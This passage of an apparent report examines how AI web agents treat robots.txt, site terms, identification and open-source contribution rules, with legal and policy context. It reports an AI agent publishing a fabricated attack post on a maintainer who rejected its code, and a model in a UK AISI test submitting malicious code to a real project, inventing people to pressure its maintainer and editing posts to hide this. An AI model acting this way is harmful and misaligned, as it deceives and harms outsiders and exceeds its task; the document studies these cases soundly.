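| Requests per question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests after a server error | 3 to 8 | 1 | 5 to 7 |
| When told to wait ten seconds | Tried again too soon, or not at all | Did not try again | Sent its usual overlapping requests |

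Both websites had a robots.txt file that let every crawler fetch everything, so the study shows whether each service read the file but not whether it would have broken a ban. The researchers' statement that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor" the file therefore goes slightly beyond their data, though a fetcher that never reads the rules can follow them only by accident. The finding is firmer for OpenAI than for xAI. The researchers identified each company's requests by a tag in the page's address, but they couldn't add a tag to the address of robots.txt. If a program posing as Safari had requested the file, they would not have known which company the request came from.

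OpenAI's practice seems to have changed within about a year. In Cloudflare's test of August 2025, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped.

The result on waiting is less serious than it sounds for Anthropic, whose fetcher gave up after one failure and so put no further load on the server. OpenAI's fetcher did retry early after one kind of error. xAI's fetcher put the most load on the sites. When the researchers set up an endless chain of redirects, OpenAI's fetcher followed one and Anthropic's followed nine, while xAI's sent between 57 and 77 requests. xAI's fetcher also read only the first half megabyte of a long page but downloaded all of it each time. At six requests per question, a site with a two-megabyte page would send 12 megabytes for an answer drawn from half a megabyte.

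xAI is also the hardest of the three to refuse. An owner who dislikes OpenAI's fetcher can tell the server to turn away anything called ChatGPT-User. xAI's requests carried the names of ordinary browsers and came from more than a thousand networks, and in a sample of 100 of them only 38 came from hosting companies, where such programs normally run. An owner who tried to block them by name or address would block human readers as well.

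### Who counts as a crawler?

OpenAI's documentation says that because a person starts each of its fetcher's visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply." Perplexity made much the same argument in its 2025 dispute with Cloudflare. Anthropic's help page says that its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for pages a user has asked for. xAI's documentation doesn't address the matter.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for treating user-triggered fetches differently from crawling. The 2022 standard for robots.txt sets rules for crawlers and does not cover fetches that a user triggers. Nobody expects Safari to check the file before it opens a link. Screen readers also process a page before a blind person can read it, and few people would want a website to be able to forbid that.

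One objection is that the standard describes crawlers as automated clients, and a fetcher is automated. Site owners used the file to state what programs may do on their sites, whatever the programs' purpose. Another objection is that fetchers undermine the trade that kept search engines well behaved, in which sites allowed crawling in return for visitors. A person with a browser may look at an advertisement or buy something, but few people go on from an AI answer to the page behind it. In a 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, Google users clicked a source inside an AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

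The strongest evidence against OpenAI's position is that it reuses fetched pages to answer other customers. Chen and colleagues asked about a page from one account, then used a second account to ask for a different code on the same page. In every trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered the second customer from the stored page without visiting the site again. OpenAI kept its copy for about half an hour, and the other two kept theirs for a day or more. The page was not fetched on the second customer's behalf, so the company is storing text for strangers, as the operator of a search index does.

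Websites can use another header, Cache-Control, to specify how long anyone may reuse a copy of a page. OpenAI and xAI ignored it under all 19 settings that the researchers tried. Anthropic, the company that follows robots.txt most faithfully, also ignored it until the middle of October 2026. It then began to fetch a new copy of any page marked "no-store", at least on the test sites.

OpenAI's argument works best for a program that opens one page for one person and keeps nothing, and is weak for a service that stores the page and shares it. In either case, OpenAI has declared itself outside the group that the norm covers, as Google did when it called a public model "experimental" and published no system card. This is harder to punish than a plain violation like Bytespider's, because people who catch a crawler ignoring the file at least agree that there was a rule. It also puts pressure on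 companies that keep to the older reading. Anthropic's assistant has to leave alone pages that OpenAI's can read, and a customer who compares the two will notice only that Anthropic's gives less informed answers.

### Agents that read the rules and break them

Terms of service are a less well-known rule than robots.txt, but more websites rely on them. For *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) reviewed the terms and robots.txt files of 1,895 of the most-visited websites. They found that 1,626 prohibited scraping, the automated copying of a site's content. Of these, 1,024 did so only in their terms, 101 only in robots.txt and 501 in both.

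The researchers then told six AI agents to scrape the front page of each site. An agent complied with a site's ban on scraping if it fetched none of the site's ordinary pages. It could still read the terms and robots.txt, within a limit of five fetches. The researchers varied the instruction, from a bare request to one that included the full text of the site's rules and a warning that breaking them might be illegal. They also gave the task to 180 people, who chose whether to press a button to scrape each of 15 sites.

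| | Plain request | Links to the rules | Full text and legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 5% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under 5% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Under 5% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Under 5% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Under 5% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
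| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

Imperial and colleagues call the human compliance rates comparable to those of the agents. That is fair for the strongest warning, but on the plain request people complied about half the time and most agents almost never did. People were not especially good at distinguishing sites that prohibited scraping from sites that did not. On a plain request, they declined to scrape 38.9% of the 269 sites with no prohibition, only ten percentage points less than for sites with one. Much of their compliance was general caution, and they lost nothing by refusing.

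The same check makes Claude's best score less impressive. When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused on 99.7% of the sites that prohibited scraping and 98.5% of those that didn't, so it was reacting to the instruction regardless of the site. It distinguished between the two much better when given the text of the rules and no warning, refusing on 83.6% of the sites that prohibited scraping and 8.2% of those that didn't.

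Agents often broke the rules even after reading them. When given links to a site's robots.txt and terms, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms 83% of the time, but complied on 14% of sites. The researchers examined 1,260 violations, and the agent had given a reason in 535 of them. In about 70% of those 535, the agent had found that robots.txt allowed the visit and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as permission.

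An agent that obeyed robots.txt but ignored terms of service would have complied on only 602 of the 1,626 sites, or 37%. The benchmark therefore tests much more than the traditional norm for crawlers. It may also test more than the law requires. In 2004 a federal appeals court enforced terms against a company that had seen them every day while querying a database, but in 2024 a judge in California found that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not stop a scraper from collecting public pages without logging in. A single visit to a front page is about the mildest possible breach. The six models date from early 2026 or before, and several of the companies have released newer ones.

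Still, most users will type something close to the plain request, and few will paste in a contract. Imperial and colleagues suggest that developers might have to supply the missing instructions themselves in the system prompt, which a model receives before the user's request. This would be easy to do, but the developer's agent would then refuse tasks that a rival's agent performs.

### What honesty costs

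Some websites shut out AI agents that openly identify themselves. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent two openly identified programs to 555 merchant sites, including those of shops, hotels and airlines. At 105 of them (18.9%), neither program could read even the home page. The share was 8% for sports and entertainment venues, 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

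The merchants were clients of two payment processors, so they are not a fair sample of the web. The researchers also refused on principle to disguise a program, so their figures don't show how many of the 105 sites a disguised one could have read. But a company that names its shopping agent may lose access to two in five travel sites, which gives it a reason to pass the agent off as Safari and have a chance at all of them. That incentive threatens the norm of identifying agents.

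Website owners would have less reason to turn away honest agents if they could recognise dishonest ones. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website that records the timing of each request, the technical details of the connection and the movements of the mouse. They used these records to tell six agents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from each other, from people and from ordinary crawlers. Their classifier made no mistakes on the full records but was much less reliable after only three requests, when an agent may already have the information it was sent to get. The agents in this test were also not trying to hide, and a company that disguises its agent could presumably make its mouse movements look more human.

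Kang and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively block bots. Many others have Cloudflare block bots for them. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked both agents and training crawlers on pages that carry advertising, for sites newly added to its service.

### Signatures and permission files

Web Bot Auth is a proposal that would let an agent prove its identity. The company behind the agent publishes a cryptographic key at its own web address and uses a matching secret key to sign each request. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature. An impostor can still call itself ChatGPT-User but can't produce OpenAI's signature. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. Adoption means that the group will work on the draft,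 not that it is finished.

A signature shows who sent a request, but not what the sender will do with the page. Signing also gives an agent no advantage unless websites treat signed visitors better than unsigned ones, so an owner who blocks all agents by default removes the incentive to sign.

Another group of proposals would give agents clearer rules. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file like robots.txt that governs what an agent does on a page. A site could let agents click the "Post" button at most ten times an hour, require a person's approval before an agent follows a link, or ask agents that open an account to add "bot" to the username. The file can also direct agents to a separate interface built for programs. Chowdhury's own proposal, terms.txt, sets terms for each purpose and can attach a price, such as a fifth of a cent per request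 for training. Software on the website's server would check signatures and payments, which added less than a thousandth of a second per request in his tests.

Marro and colleagues accept that a file cannot change anyone's incentives, but they think many agents break rules because the rules are ambiguous, not because their makers are hostile. The ScrapeBench results lend this some support, since most of the reasons agents gave involved two documents that disagreed or a contract they misread. A single file with fixed terms would remove both problems, and a developer could enforce it in ordinary code without relying on a model's judgement. The file would not stop a company from disguising its fetcher. Marro and colleagues also concede that sites that depend on advertising may not want agents at all.

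Adoption of these mechanisms is at an early stage. Chowdhury's comparison lists the preference signals and Web Bot Auth as drafts, Cloudflare's system for charging crawlers as a test version, and the permission files as proposals. It lists only robots.txt as a finished standard. The comparison does not include user counts.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first important lawsuit about AI agents began with a dispute over whether an agent should identify itself. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon in a customer's own account. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself, Perplexity chose not to have it do so, and Amazon sued in late 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case went on.

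On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the judges' reasoning. They read the law as covering access by a person, and they considered the assistant a tool. Comet runs on the customer's computer, where it takes pictures of the Amazon page the browser has loaded. It sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. A claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason.

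Perplexity compared the assistant to Safari filling in an address at the checkout. Amazon answered that an agent that shops by itself is far more than a browser, and the judges didn't decide which view was right. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Firefox maker Mozilla also signed, supplied much of the court's account of how Comet works. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

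This is close to OpenAI's argument that the person who asks is the real visitor, but the reasoning depends on where the software runs. Claude-User and ChatGPT-User send requests from cloud networks straight to the website, so a court could easily find that Anthropic or OpenAI is the one gaining access. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that no court had decided the question before and that the judges ruled only on the facts in front of them.

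On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit declined Amazon's request to reconsider its August opinion. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes that opinion, which held that an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of ..."

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a notice that unauthorised agents break Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed." Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers'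 login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see anyone's passwords.

Amazon also has commercial reasons for this. It objects that agents bypass the personal recommendations on its pages, and a shopper who never sees a page can't decide to buy something because of what's on it. But its demand that agents "operate openly" reflects the same norm the KAUST researchers tested, and Amazon is one of the few website owners with the means to enforce it. It recognised Muse without being told its name, which a small shop could not have done.

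A contract claim is awkward for Amazon. If the customer counts as the visitor, the customer is the one who breaks the Conditions of Use, and Amazon won't want to close the accounts of people trying to spend money. To win against Perplexity, Amazon will probably have to show that Perplexity itself agreed to the conditions or led customers to break them. That question has been back with the court in San Francisco since September.

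## AI agents in open-source projects and online communities

Amazon can detect and block an agent that doesn't identify itself. Volunteer projects have far less money and rely largely on reputation. Maintainers and editors trust people whose earlier work they have seen, but an agent arrives with no earlier work and often no known owner. Wikipedia's editors faced a milder form of this problem in 2002, when programs first began to edit the site, and the rules they devised still work.

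### Wikipedia's rules for bots

A Wikipedia bot is a program that does repetitive jobs, such as correcting common misspellings. In 2002, one of the earliest, Rambot, created roughly 30,000 short articles about American towns from census data and swamped the page where editors watched each other's changes. Wikipedia still allows bots, but its bot policy requires them to be harmless and useful, and to have approval, their own account and a responsible operator.

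A bot's operator first describes the task. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group discuss it, usually allow a short trial, review the bot's edits and then approve it for that task only. On Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's sister site for images, a bot account's name should normally include the word "Bot". The account's page must clearly identify the operator, who must promptly repair any damage. If a bot misbehaves, an administrator can block it in seconds, and other editors can restore the pages because Wikipedia keeps every earlier version.

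These parts supply most of the six conditions for a norm to survive:

- Approval makes the rule clear. The task is on record, so anybody can compare the bot's edits with it.
- The separate, labelled account makes violations easy to see and trace.
- The named operator supplies the continuing dealings. A program has no standing to lose, but its operator is usually an editor of some years who wants to remain one.
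- The block is a sanction that costs an administrator almost nothing. It is also a technical fallback, since it works whether or not the operator agrees.

Operators also gain little by skipping approval, which is free. But the policy depends on people declaring their programs, and someone who pastes a chatbot's text into an article from an ordinary account doesn't declare anything. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia began letting editors nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion. In March 2026 it prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own prose or translate from other editions. Editors who enforce these newer rules have to guess from the writing whether someone used a language model.

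### What software projects ask for

People contribute to an open-source project by sending a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews and then accepts or closes. Maintainers will spend hours on a beginner's clumsy patch because some beginners become maintainers. AI strains this arrangement much as it strained curl's handling of flaw reports, because people can now produce plausible patches faster than maintainers can check them.

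Gentoo, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, was among the first to respond. Its council banned contributions made with AI language tools in April 2024, citing quality, ethics and copyright, including the risk that a model reproduces someone's licensed code without the licence. Debian, a much larger Linux project, argued over a project-wide rule in early 2026 and ended the discussion without a vote. Other projects chose something in between:

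| Project | AI-written code | What the contributor must do | Sanction or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Banned | Not use AI tools | Refusal |
| Zig, a programming language | Banned, along with AI-written prose | Not use AI tools | Refusal |
| Linux kernel | Allowed | Credit the AI help in a tag and take responsibility for the patch | Only a person may sign off a patch |
| Ghostty, a terminal program | Allowed | Disclose it | A public list of denounced contributors |
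| Debian | No project-wide rule as of early 2026 | Satisfy the individual maintainer | Up to the maintainer |

The Linux kernel's rule on AI tools extends an older requirement that every patch carry a sign-off, a line in which a named person certifies the right to submit the code. An AI tool may not add that line. Like Wikipedia's requirement for a named operator, the sign-off identifies a responsible person. The maintainers recently stopped requiring contributors to name the model they used, to avoid giving free advertising to companies that sell proprietary software.

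Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, looked for such rules in 2,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found them in 245, about one in eight. With 36 well-known projects added, they had 281 policies to classify:

| Rule | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbids it | 14.9% |
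| Requires a person to understand, review or test the work | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor responsible | 43.4% |

Many projects that accept AI-written code still want people to write their own comments and discussion posts. About 28% of the policies forbid AI in comments and discussions, and 14% permit it.

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026), a smaller study published in May, found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI. Hora and his co-authors conclude that projects are not becoming stricter. The evidence for this is weak, because the second study covered more projects and more kinds of file, which could explain the five-point difference between the studies. Their evidence that these policies are new is stronger. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers have already revised half of them.

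The rules also conflict. The Apache Kafka data-processing project asks for a tag that credits the AI tool, such as one naming it as co-author. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove such tags. Some coding agents add them automatically, so contributors can break a rule they don't know exists.

### Why disclose?

Hora and colleagues classified what projects ask for but did not measure whether contributors comply. Compliance is difficult to measure and enforce because unlabeled AI-written code looks like other code. Curl's experience is discouraging, since people stopped admitting to AI use after a few reports.

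Labeling a patch as AI-assisted also invites closer scrutiny. Suppose a project accepts 50% of patches without an AI label and 30% of those with one. A contributor who used AI and sends only one patch has a better chance of acceptance by hiding it. Now suppose reviewers catch one hidden use in ten and ban the offender. Someone planning 20 patches can expect about 4.4 acceptances by hiding AI use and six by disclosing it, and the two strategies break even at around 12 patches. Under these assumptions, the rule gives regular contributors an incentive to disclose, but not people who send one patch and leave, who were the bigger worry.

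Maintainers can make hiding AI use less rewarding. The Deno project, which develops a system for running JavaScript programs, promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests if its reviewers suspect undisclosed use. Under this policy, reviewers may also reject work by honest programmers whose style resembles a chatbot's.

Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against bad AI contributions in the policies. Almost half (91) were closing the pull request with little or no review, and another 39 were banning or blocking the user. Only 26 excluded fully autonomous agents. Closing a request takes seconds, so maintainers can keep doing it however many arrive. Ghostty goes further and keeps a public list of people who have submitted bad AI work. It blocks their future contributions, and other projects may consult the list too. As with the e-mail blocklists, this spreads the work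 of enforcement, but someone listed by mistake can be blocked from several projects.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, requires human involvement in new code. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed a pull request from an account called MJ Rathbun, which he had identified as an AI agent. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work unattended through its own accounts. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied, "Judge the code, not the coder," and linked to a blog post it had published about Shambaugh.

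The agent's post, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and prejudice and contained invented details. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the incident, Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly when people had read its post but not the full exchange.

The agent's complaint has some appeal, because the quality of code doesn't depend on who wrote it. Shambaugh answers that the task was meant for teaching. He had found the possible speed-up himself and spent longer describing it for a beginner than he would have spent writing the code, which makes sense only if the beginner might return to the project. The maintainers later decided that the change was too fragile to be worth making, so they would have refused it from anyone.

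The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the post and called the project a social experiment. According to this account, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it, had not seen the attack before it went up, and usually answered the agent's questions with messages like "you respond, dont ask me". A file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained the instruction "Don't be an asshole" as well as one not to back down.

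Nobody can check much of this. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a person did everything while posing as a machine. His best evidence is the activity log, which shows the account working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack about eight hours in. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* casts more doubt on such agents in general, because much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for them, clearly came from people.

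Shambaugh was punished for enforcing his project's rule. Herrmann and his co-authors saw something similar in their experiments, where some students paid to punish generous participants. Gossip helped keep order in Shasta County because it was easy to spread and neighbours could judge the person spreading it. An agent makes gossip even easier to spread, but its readers know nothing about the source.

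The technology site Ars Technica then published an article on the story containing quotations that AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as an example of reputation working as it should, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication wanted to win them back.

### The test that reached real people

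The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do before their public release. In July 2026 it gave models from several developers a hacking exercise on a simulated network, without the developers' cyber safeguards and with internet access. In 122 runs, it found 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

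In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and made up several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), when someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

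The conditions were unusual. The safeguards were off, which is never the case for ordinary customers, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the model sometimes did the same thing with correct instructions.

It may also have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the run in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, although it usually said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still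 attacked in three of 25 replays.

A model can state a norm correctly and break it in the same situation. The researchers suspect that training pushed the model towards finishing tasks and that its reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional were excuses, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

They also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four others did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

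When Opus 5 held back, it mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 was mostly stopped by practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. Anthropic's models since Mythos 5 did much better, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested. They may have absorbed the norm, or they may behave better only when they think they are being tested.

### Whom a sanction can reach

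| | Matplotlib | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| The account | Matplotlib closed its request, and it went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down | GitHub disabled the fake accounts, according to tbreak, a technology site |
| The operator | Anonymous, and faced only criticism | AISI, which disclosed the incident itself and changed its testing |
| The developer | Several companies, none publicly identified | Anthropic and OpenAI, by name |

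Communities can exclude an account, but accounts are easy to replace. Canter had to find another internet provider when his cut him off, while the model in AISI's test considered taking a new identity. Shame has no effect on the software. The matplotlib agent posted an apology, but the attack stayed online, and the agent went on sending code to other projects. As Shambaugh points out, an agent's operator can also edit or copy it at will, so there is no lasting individual to carry a bad reputation.

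Shame can influence an operator whose identity is known. AISI had a reputation to protect, reported what had happened within a week of finding it, and promised live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. The person behind MJ Rathbun left the agent running for six days after the attack and, as far as anyone knows, faced no consequences. GitHub's terms of service let a person register an account for a program and hold that person responsible for it. But unlike Wikimedia, GitHub doesn't require the person's name on the account, so a maintainer with a complaint has nobody to take it to.

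Developers are easier to find, and only they can change how a model behaves for all its users at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that, five days before AISI's disclosure, the company reported three cases of its own in which Claude models, again without cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems. Journalists, customers and governments could press the company for an explanation. The matplotlib operator avoided this kind of pressure by switching between models from several companies, so that no single company could see all of the activity.

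### Developers' rules and disclosure laws

Some developers publish rules of conduct for their models. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says the model should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including people who are not its customers. A fake reviewer breaks that rule, and Anthropic called the behaviour in AISI's test "a severe form of dishonesty". OpenAI's Model Spec, as of late 2025, focused on honesty towards users and on keeping an agent within the scope its user had agreed to. Anthropic's wording is more useful to a maintainer dealing with someone else's agent. But neither document is a contract with that maintainer, and an agent's operator adds their own instructions.

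California was early to legislate against bots that pass for people. Its law, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. People who clearly disclose that they are using a bot are not liable. Neither the matplotlib agent nor the model in AISI's test was selling anything or campaigning, so the law would not have applied to them.

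Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. The act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to this duty, so software like OpenClaw could well fall under it. But the duty applies to the system's provider, and the act's definition of a "deployer", a user with duties, excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The rules for deployers probably wouldn't apply to a hobbyist who runs an agent from home.

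Disclosure would have helped the maintainer whom the fake accounts were pressuring, but not Shambaugh, who knew from the start that he was dealing with a machine and could not find out whose it was. He has called for rules that trace an agent to its operator and make the operator liable. Wikimedia Commons already asks anyone who wants to run a bot there to make it traceable to them.
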